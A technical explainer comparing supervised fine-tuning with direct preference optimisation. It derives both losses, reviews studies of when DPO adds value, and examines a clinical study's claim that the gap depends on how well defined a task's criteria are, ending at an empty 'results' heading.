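# When Direct Preference Optimisation Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning, and How the Gap Depends on the Task's Criteria

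## How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation learn

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjust a language model after its initial general training on large amounts of text. SFT raises the probability of example answers. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers often use SFT first and then DPO. A study of clinical language tasks proposed that SFT is enough where a simple rule determines which answer is right, and that DPO adds most where quality is a matter of more abstract judgement. The reason may lie in what information each method takes from its training data.

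### The SFT loss

For present purposes a language model is a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible answer $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$, and these probabilities sum to one. The model produces an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

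where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the prompt demands a yes or a no, nearly all the probability sits on two short answers. If it asks for a summary of a letter, the probability spreads over an enormous number of acceptable and unacceptable texts.

A training record for SFT holds a prompt and one example answer, $y^+$. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that answer:

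$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The loss is about 0.11 for an example answer with probability 0.9, 0.69 for one with probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss is a sum with one term for each token. In a forty-token answer where a single token states the diagnosis, that token contributes one of the forty terms.

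SFT rewards resemblance to the examples. Suppose a hundred experts answer the same prompt, seventy with answer A and thirty with answer B. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, whether or not A is the better answer. SFT also trains the model to reproduce an example's faults along with its merits. Nor does the loss single out bad answers. When the example gains probability, other answers must lose some, but the loss is the same whichever of them lose it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, therefore call token-level imitation an indirect proxy for qualities that belong to a response as a whole, such as truthfulness or safety. They add that SFT can teach such qualities when the examples represent them well enough, and much of the dispute about DPO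 is over how often this is the case.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each DPO training record contains a prompt, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In an example from OpenAI's customer guide *Direct preference optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer reports morning cloud, a high and a low, while the rejected answer says only that it is not particularly cold. Both answer the question, and the label records that the first is better. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, such a label does not mean that the chosen answer is the only valid one, and it may be the better of two weak candidates.

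To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

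If two answers have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 0.73 chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 0.95 chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model is fairly restrictive because it puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. Under it, disagreement among judges implies that two answers are close in quality, when the judges may be applying different standards.

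### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is more complex. In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that training the language model directly with a single loss can replace both steps.

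**Step 1: the objective.** RLHF looks for the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. In the second, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays frozen during training and is usually the model produced by SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log (p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without this penalty, the best solution would put all its probability on whichever answer had the highest reward, and a reward estimated from a limited set of comparisons is least reliable for answers far from those the judges compared. The setting beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly the model is penalised for diverging from the reference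 model.

**Step 2: its solution.** Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

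$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the solution. It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. This solution is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute.

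**Step 3: the reward in terms of the model.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Used this way, the formula recovers a reward from a model. The reward is beta times the log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the optimal model and its probability under the reference model.

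**Step 4.** The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in the subtraction.

**Step 5: the loss.** It remains to put the model in training, $p$, in the place of $p^*$ and to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the recorded preference:

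$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Every quantity in this expression is available from two models and one pair of answers.

### What the DPO loss rewards

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are normally identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that later in training, with beta at 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and -3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios differ by 5, so the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47.

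The same log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.08 with beta at 0.5, and a loss of 0.67, barely below the starting value, with beta at 0.01. A higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference model because a modest departure removes most of the loss and training slows, whereas at a low beta much larger departures still reduce the loss. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and describes higher ones as more conservative.

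The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights, shows the relation to SFT more clearly. For one pair, with $m$ for the scaled margin, it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT update on the chosen answer. The second is the same update on the rejected answer with its sign reversed. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example above, and it shrinks towards zero as the pair becomes well separated. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor.

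Because the loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, it is the same for -1 and -6 as for +2 and -3, even though the chosen answer has lost probability in the first case. Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) shows the contrast with SFT in a small example with three possible answers and one training pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The SFT loss is zero only if the model gives the first answer a probability of 1. The DPO loss is also zero if the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.8, in which case it usually produces the third answer, which no judge has compared with anything.

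A second contrast concerns what each method would converge to with unlimited data. SFT on the chosen answers ends at the distribution of chosen answers. For DPO, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a different end point, on the assumption that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

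Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model, and make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the chosen answers and 50%, 40% and 10% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers would give C a probability of 0.2, its share of those answers. But C is also the only answer that judges choose more often than they reject, by two to one. With beta at 0.1, the DPO formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, which gives C more than 99% of the probability. Actual training runs last one or two passes through the data and may not come near this limit, but they still move probability according to how often an answer wins relative to how often it loses, whereas SFT follows only how often it occurs among the chosen answers.

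### The data, and why SFT usually comes first

SFT needs good answers to imitate, written by a person or generated by a capable model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones. DPO needs two answers and a judgement of which is better, which can cost less than producing a good answer. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to annotate school mathematics problems, and each SFT example cost 0.23 US cents, compared with 0.11 cents for a preference label. Some pairs need no judge. In a task with two labels, the wrong label can serve as the rejected answer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also built pairs without a judge for *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from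 a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion parameters.

OpenAI's two guides divide tasks between the methods much as the clinical study does. They recommend SFT for uses that include classification and output in a fixed format, and DPO for summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone. The guides give no measurements to support this advice.

DPO's derivation gives one reason to run SFT first. DPO adjusts a reference model, so that model should already assign a fair amount of probability to the kind of answer that the pairs contain. Rafailov and colleagues use an SFT model as the reference, and where none exists, they train one on the chosen answers. OpenAI also advises running SFT on all or some of the preferred answers before DPO.

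Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, varying how they divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. DPO applied directly to a base model, one with general training only, improved the smaller models little or not at all. In the larger ones it eventually helped with instruction following and summaries but did little for mathematics. The researchers read fifty answers to mathematics problems and found a likely cause. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed in the system message to reason in steps. DPO on 10,000 examples produced some reasoning but did not teach the required format. Using a tenth of that number for SFT first fixed the format and raised the scores substantially. Lowering beta, which weakens the penalty for departing from the base model, helped slightly.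 Both results fit the explanation that the reference model kept DPO close to a bad starting point.

SFT first is a habit with good reasons behind it, though, and as Raschka notes, the DPO loss does not strictly require it. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the order hardly matters. The task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. DPO from the start came within half a percentage point of SFT. With two possible answers and a fixed form of prompt there is no format to learn and nowhere else for the probability to go. (The study's DPO loss, as printed, leaves out the reference model, so it is not quite the loss derived above.)

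### Three comparisons

A reported gap (the number of points by which DPO beats SFT) can come from any of three experiments, which researchers often conflate.

Comparing DPO alone with SFT alone, from the same starting model, shows whether either loss is sufficient by itself. The comparison is less informative about the pattern proposed for clinical tasks, because DPO may lose for lack of prior SFT, whatever the task's criteria. *Balancing the Budget* reports such failures, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) similarly finds that DPO on a fixed set of pairs often fails to surpass SFT in larger models unless it starts from an SFT model. *Metis-SPECS* (2025), by contrast, finds an advantage for DPO when comparing the two as first stages before reinforcement learning, for a model that handles images and text. SFT used only the chosen answers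 and DPO the full pairs, and the DPO model was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts.

Comparing SFT and DPO fairly is difficult because a preference pair contains twice as many answers as an SFT example, and a dataset built for one method may favour it. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) used a main dataset designed for DPO, so it repeated the comparison on data closer to ordinary SFT material, including a version restricted to chosen answers of under thirty words. DPO's advantage in data efficiency shrank, but DPO did not fall behind SFT.

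More commonly, studies compare SFT followed by DPO with SFT alone. This comparison is useful to a developer who has an SFT model and is deciding whether to add a DPO stage. It is weak evidence about the DPO loss itself, because the second stage also adds training and usually new prompts and answers. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, the DPO stage raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of chat answers, from 42.2 to 69.7. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the score fell slightly, from 87.7 to 87.3. The same stage raised the score on MATH, a set of problems with checkable answers, from 74.4 to 86.6. The first two results seem to fit the clinical pattern, but the MATH result does not. None of these results shows how much SFT on the new material would have achieved.

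That requires the third experiment, which compares SFT followed by DPO with continued SFT. The control group receives a second round of SFT on the chosen answers, so both groups have the same starting point and the same good answers. The table lists four results, each on its own scale. No row has an entry in every column, so none of these studies shows all three comparisons for one task.

| Task and study | SFT alone | DPO alone | Continued SFT | SFT then DPO |
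|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, accuracy (*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*) | 89.87 | 89.46 | – | 90.05 |
| Ten benchmarks, average, 7B Think model (Ettinger and colleagues) | 70.3 | – | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AlpacaEval, Open Assistant data (Pan and colleagues) | 12.7 | – | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| AlpacaEval, UltraFeedback data (Pan and colleagues) | 12.7 | – | 35.8 | 37.6 |

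The last row shows how misleading the second kind of comparison can be. DPO gains 24.9 points over SFT alone, but continued SFT, which uses no rejected answers, gains 23.1. Pan and colleagues had predicted something close to this for the version of DPO in their experiment, which keeps the chosen answers fixed and samples new rejected ones from the model during training. When beta is small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays near one half for every pair. The average of $\nabla \log p$ over a model's own samples is always zero, so the push away from the rejected answers cancels out to a first approximation. This leaves the SFT update on the chosen answers plus a mild pull towards the reference model.

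Olmo 3 gives the opposite result. DPO leads the SFT model by 2.6 points and continued SFT by 8.4, because continued SFT made the model worse on every benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were no longer worth imitating because they were weaker than the examples in the earlier SFT stage. The model that wrote those answers averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training, so if the conjecture is right, a teacher's score does not reliably show whether its answers still make good SFT data. The contrast between a strong model's answers and a very weak one's was still useful. The original DPO paper reports a milder case in summarisation, where more SFT on the chosen answers did not significantly improve the SFT model, while DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), however, continued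 SFT matched or slightly outperformed DPO for agents that reason with formal logic solvers.

The third comparison comes nearest to testing the objective, but its result depends heavily on whether the model can still learn by imitating the chosen answers. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because a reference model restrains DPO but not continued SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the SFT loss from an objective with a KL penalty like the one in Step 1, and finds that the penalty becomes a constant and so no longer affects training. The paper also gives the usual learning rates as 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a fortyfold difference. In its experiments, lowering the rate in the SFT stage raised win rates after the later DPO stage by up to six percentage points. A continued-SFT control at the usual rate may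 therefore do badly partly because it moves the model too far. Wang and colleagues also derive variants of the SFT loss that keep the penalty, and a control using one of those would come closer to isolating the effect of the rejected answers.

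## What it means for a task's criteria to be well defined

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed the pattern for clinical tasks in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. Anyone applying it to another task first has to decide whether that task has what they call "well-defined criteria", a phrase that can refer to at least five properties: there is an explicit rule for judging answers, competent judges agree, answers take little effort to check, only one answer is acceptable, or the example answers are already as good as the task allows. Other researchers have divided tasks between SFT and DPO in similar ways, but they rely on different properties, so their predictions sometimes conflict.

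### The five properties

A task has an explicit rule if someone can write its criterion down so that a stranger would apply it in the same way. One can test this by giving the written criterion to people who had no part in writing it and comparing their labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran an experiment close to this test. They randomly split sixty annotators into three groups of twenty, and every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by personal feeling, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group had only a short definition of hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The raw percentages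 of agreement (74, 94 and 73) are closer together because chance alone would have produced roughly 70% agreement on these posts, as the kappa values imply. A written definition is therefore not enough to make a rule explicit, since this one left annotators about as divided as those who went by personal feeling.

An explicit rule helps people agree, but they can also agree without one. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which a grader scores the model's own answers during training and high-scoring answers become more probable. Its practical test is whether conscientious experts reach the same answers when they work independently, with only the instructions and information that the model receives. The result depends on which cases the experts see. Röttger and colleagues point out that datasets of clear hate and clear non-hate can show very high agreement even with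 minimal guidelines. By contrast, *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even when they apply criminal law, whose definitions are about as prescriptive as possible.

Ease of checking is separate from agreement. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test need not be fast, and on a wrong answer it may run forever. In practice, the effort of checking matters a great deal. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of how it compares with the effort of solving. Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about the same work either way, and the claims in an essay may take longer to check than the essay took to write. Preparing an answer key makes a competition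 problem trivial to grade, and preparing a good set of test cases does the same for many programs. An assessment of a task should therefore measure how long it takes to grade a new answer with the materials at hand and how often the grade is right, since Wei treats speed and low noise as separate requirements.

A task has a single acceptable answer if no other answer that differs in substance, and not only in wording, could earn the same grade. A yes-or-no diagnosis is such a task, but a programming problem nearly always has more than one acceptable answer. The dataset used in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* contains 120,833 programs that pass all the tests for 4,500 problems, or about 27 per problem.

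The remaining property, a known optimum, holds when the example answers are known to be as good as the task allows, so that no amount of effort could produce an answer the criterion ranks higher. McCarthy's paper ends by excluding problems that lack this property. A problem is not well defined in McCarthy's sense if some answers are more satisfactory than others and there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer can be improved. Unlike the other four properties, this one depends on the training examples as well as on the task. A program that passes every test is optimal if the criterion is correctness, but may be far from optimal if the criterion is speed.

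### Seven tasks

The table applies these tests to seven tasks. The first four are those of Savage and colleagues.

| Task | Explicit rule | Judges agree | Cheap to check | One acceptable answer | Known optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection diagnosis by two stated signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triage of patient messages | In part | Not measured | Yes, given a physician's label | Yes | Yes, if the label is right |
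| Exam questions with an answer key | No | Yes, given the key | Yes, given the key | Nearly | Yes |
| Summaries of hospital notes | Only for length | Not measured | By a model judge, with some noise | No | No |
| Fast code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hate-speech categories | Only with detailed guidelines | Mostly, with detailed guidelines | Yes, given a label | Only with detailed guidelines | Only with detailed guidelines |
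| Instructions with countable constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For the constraint alone |

Infection diagnosis has all five properties, partly because of how Savage and colleagues built the dataset. A passage counts as a urinary tract infection if it describes both pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) and lower urinary tract symptoms. GPT-4 wrote 400 passages with symptoms and 400 without, and three physicians then corrected them and added variety. Because the intended label was set before each passage was written, there was little room for doubt about it.

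It is harder to say whether triage criteria are well defined. A physician among the authors used a written list of criteria to sort 2,400 messages from Stanford clinics by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. Yet the study describes triage criteria as abstract and nonexplicit. Both can be true, because a list may name the relevant considerations and still leave it to clinical judgement whether a message meets them. No second person labelled the messages, so the study cannot show how closely someone else using the same list would have agreed with the physician. The researchers also left out messages that were ambiguous or needed no response, which reduced the set to 1,800. The remaining messages are probably easier to sort than a clinic's ordinary mail.

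The exam questions come from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. Savage and colleagues kept questions on diagnosis and treatment and removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to produce its own answers. At least two physicians graded each answer, accepting anything equivalent to the key or equally correct, and they agreed on 97.2% of the grades. This shows that they could recognise a match with the key, but not that they would have reached the same answers unaided, and the key contains no rule for reaching them. Answering a question can take several steps of reasoning from a patient's history to a treatment, even though a grader can quickly compare the result with the key.

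Fast code presents a different difficulty, because there may be a faster program that nobody has found. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* measures speed by counting the instructions that the processor executes, which is more stable than running time and allows any two programs to be compared exactly. Each training pair matches the most efficient of the programs collected for a problem with the least efficient. In the evaluation, a program earns full credit if it passes all the tests and is more efficient than a baseline solution supplied with the problem, and any further speed earns nothing. So the training criterion has no known optimum, but a program can be shown to have fully met the test criterion, which requires only that a correct program be fast enough.

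Hate-speech labelling can be either of two tasks. In what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation, the labels record what different people believe, and disagreement between annotators is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief that the dataset's creators have chosen and written into the guidelines. A social media company enforcing its content policy wants prescriptive labels, and the guidelines for these can be long. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. *Hate Speech Criteria* argues that most existing datasets should ideally be prescriptive, since they are meant to train classifiers that give one label per message. Some borderline posts will still need personal judgement, because no guidelines cover every case.

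An instruction such as "answer in under fifty words" sets an explicit rule that a short program can check, but countless answers satisfy it. Whether the optimum is known depends on how much of the answer one is judging. A forty-word reply fully meets the word limit but may still answer the question poorly. Summarisation tasks combine a constraint of this sort with a much vaguer demand. Savage and colleagues asked for summaries of two or three sentences for an internal medicine physician, used GPT-4's summaries as the chosen answers, and had GPT-4 score the results on a five-point scale. The sentences are easy to count, but no similarly simple rule determines which facts the physician needs, and there is no reason to think that GPT-4's summaries were the best possible.

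### Four ways of drawing the line

Savage and colleagues distinguish clear criteria from abstract ones, which corresponds most closely to whether a task has an explicit rule. They describe infection diagnosis as recognising a strict text-based criterion and triage as recognising an abstract one. But they also call the tasks on the SFT side simple and those on the DPO side complex, and a task can be difficult even when its criteria are clear. For the exam questions, a good answer is one that agrees with the key, which is about as clear as a criterion can be, but the reasoning makes the task hard. If the exam questions belong on the DPO side, it must be because of the reasoning or because no rule leads to the answer.

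*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* instead classifies tasks by whether they have an objectively verifiable optimal solution. It lists correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure that an automatic checker can detect) as criteria that favour SFT, and speed, low complexity and brevity as criteria that favour DPO. The argument rests on likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen answer. If that answer is already optimal, SFT moves the model towards it, while DPO can move the model away. If better answers exist, the displaced probability may go to one of them. According to the paper, it goes to whichever answer was most probable before the update. The DPO loss doesn't guarantee that this answer is better, so the argument explains how DPO could improve on its examples but doesn't show that it will.

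The other half of the argument, that a loss of probability for the chosen answer is harmful when that answer is optimal, is right if there is only one optimal answer. But a typical problem has 27 correct programs, so DPO does harm only if it moves probability to incorrect programs rather than to other correct ones. The paper's classification of low complexity is also debatable, because some problems do have a known optimum. The paper measures complexity by the number of independent paths through a program, so a correct program with a single path cannot be improved on.

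A third source is *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small chat model that a team at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, trained with SFT and then DPO. Li and colleagues write that preference learning helps most where the evaluation criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable". They don't define the phrase, but their remarks on open-ended writing suggest what it means. Such writing rarely has a single best answer, so the model gains more from learning what makes one answer better than another than from imitating one reference answer. On this reading, DPO helps when a judge can rank answers but could not list all the good ones. This mainly means that the task has more than one acceptable answer, and an explicit rule may still exist for judging them. For example, Li and colleagues name length control as a representative success of DPO, and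 a program can check length perfectly.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO when quality is subjective or hard to measure objectively, or when tone, style and clarity matter, typically in tasks with several valid outputs. It advises against SFT for tasks with subjective quality, and against DPO for entirely new tasks or where people have no clear preference. Subjectivity here combines two of the five properties, the absence of agreement and the absence of a single acceptable answer. But judges can't all be free to differ, because the guide calls for a consistent order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A company choosing its brand voice does something close to prescriptive annotation, because it can decide which voice it wants even though none is objectively correct.

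The guide's demonstration illustrates this. The task is to make a fictional company's customer assistant sound energetic and friendly, and a model scores each reply from 0 to 4. A score of 3 requires a warm tone and at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase. This is close to an explicit rule, and part of it can be checked by counting. The same guide also lists customising tone among the uses of SFT, and OpenAI promises in its SFT guide that the method will more reliably produce a desired style, so a developer who cares only about tone could find support for either method.

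For some tasks that fit neither description, OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). These are tasks where expert graders agree on the ideal output, such as medical diagnosis from a patient's history. RFT is available only for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI says a task for RFT should be "guess-proof", because a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. It suggests, for example, turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, as Savage and colleagues did with their exam. Triage into two classes would not be guess-proof, because a model could often guess the right class.

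This advice will soon have little use on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base model shuts down. Of the three base models OpenAI lists for DPO, GPT-4.1 nano shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. The guidance still shows how a large provider divided tasks between the methods, and developers can follow it with open models.

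### Where the predictions differ

All four lines place infection diagnosis under SFT and summaries under DPO, so results on those two tasks cannot show which line is right. The table gives the predictions for the other five tasks. "SFT" means SFT should be enough, and "DPO" means adding DPO should help. The researchers made some of these predictions, and the rest come from applying their wording to tasks they did not discuss.

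| Task | Clear or abstract criteria | Verifiable optimum or none | Enumerable or discriminative | Objective or subjective quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of patient messages | DPO | SFT, if a physician's label counts as verification | SFT | SFT |
| Exam questions with an answer key | DPO | SFT | SFT | RFT |
| Fast code | SFT | DPO | DPO | Probably RFT |
| Hate speech, by personal judgement | DPO | DPO | SFT | Unclear |
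| Instructions with countable constraints | SFT | SFT for the constraint alone | DPO | SFT |

Savage and colleagues disagree with the other sources about triage and the exam questions. In both tasks a correct example answer leaves nothing to improve, so a theory based on the known optimum predicts no gain from DPO. A triage question also has only two possible answers, and OpenAI lists classification under SFT. Savage and colleagues did find gains from DPO on the exam questions and on most of the triage comparisons, so either the lack of a usable rule matters more than the other accounts allow or something else about the training produced the gains. Triage is the weaker test because, if one physician's judgement doesn't count as objective verification, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* would also predict a gain there.

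The position reverses for fast code. An instruction count is as strict a criterion as the two signs of infection, so SFT should suffice by Savage and colleagues' wording. They could reply that writing efficient programs is complex, but the distinction would then depend on the task's difficulty rather than the clarity of its criterion. DPO should bring a gain under both the verifiable-optimum and discriminative-criteria distinctions, because many programs are acceptable and some are probably better than the examples. OpenAI recommends RFT for tasks with measurable feedback, and speed is measurable, although its 2025 guide also lists the quality and style of generated code among the uses of DPO.

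The sources conflict most directly on countable constraints. Li and colleagues treat length control as a success for DPO, while OpenAI recommends SFT for correcting failures to follow instructions. Both could be right if SFT is enough to teach a model that a constraint exists, while DPO helps it avoid near misses, such as a sixty-word answer to a request for fifty. Such an answer may resemble the examples in every respect except length, and a preference pair can isolate that difference.

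For hate speech, the prediction depends on the annotation guidelines. Detailed guidelines make the task resemble infection diagnosis, and all four lines then favour SFT. If annotators go by personal feeling, the criterion is abstract and no label is objectively optimal, which points to DPO. But there are still only two labels, which points to SFT according to Li and colleagues. OpenAI's advice supports SFT because the task is classification and DPO because the judgement is subjective. OpenAI also warns against DPO where the preference signal is unclear, and a kappa of 0.20 suggests it would be unclear here. *Hate Speech Criteria* mentions another option: training a model to predict the proportion of annotators who would call a post hateful. Each post then has one acceptable answer even though the annotators disagree.

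## The clinical study that proposed the pattern

Savage and colleagues wanted to help hospital informatics staff decide when to use SFT and when to use DPO, because medicine had little guidance on this. A preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), came out in September 2024, and the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the final article a year later. The preprint covers five tasks and the article four, omitting a task that had a clear criterion and on which SFT failed, so both versions matter for judging the pattern.

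### Training and testing

The researchers used two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v2, both already trained to follow instructions. They drew on a review of 519 studies of language models in medicine to choose tasks that seemed likely to benefit from fine-tuning. They split each task's data into a training set, an evaluation set for tracking the loss during training, a development set for choosing between trained models, and a test set for the final scores.

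The study first ran SFT and kept the model that did best on the development set. It then ran DPO from that model and again kept the best result. Finally, it compared the original, SFT and DPO models on the test set. The gap in this study is therefore the performance of SFT followed by DPO minus that of SFT alone. The study had no DPO-only group and no continued-SFT control.

Savage and colleagues used the same prompts and chosen answers in both stages, so the DPO stage added only the rejected answers and more training. This makes the comparison cleaner than one where the second stage also adds new prompts or better examples. In both stages they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸, and for DPO they also tried beta at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They first ran each configuration for 1,000 steps, then looked for the point where the validation error levelled off and trained the model again for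 that number of steps.

| Task | Training and test examples | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection diagnosis | 300 and 200 | Correct diagnosis | The other diagnosis | Match with the physicians' label |
| Message triage (two labels) | 1,300 and 200 | One physician's label | The other label | Match with that physician's label |
| Exam questions | 4,095 and 410 | Answer key | A wrong option from the exam, picked at random | At least two physicians |
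| Summaries of hospital notes | 4,500 and 300 | GPT-4's summary | Summary by Llama 2 7B | GPT-4, from 1 to 5 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory values (preprint only) | 700 and 200 | Correct diagnosis | An incorrect diagnosis | Match with the label |

The article's overview lists 700 passages in the infection dataset, but its text describes 800. The dataset's four parts also add up to 800, so 700 is probably a mistake.

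The preprint's extra task concerned hyponatraemia, a low level of sodium in the blood. The model had to choose between three causes: loss of fluid, drinking too much fluid, and a hormone disorder that makes the body retain water. All 1,200 cases had the same wording and differed only in three laboratory values. The researchers generated the values at random within ranges consistent with each cause, and each cause accounted for a third of the cases.

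### The results

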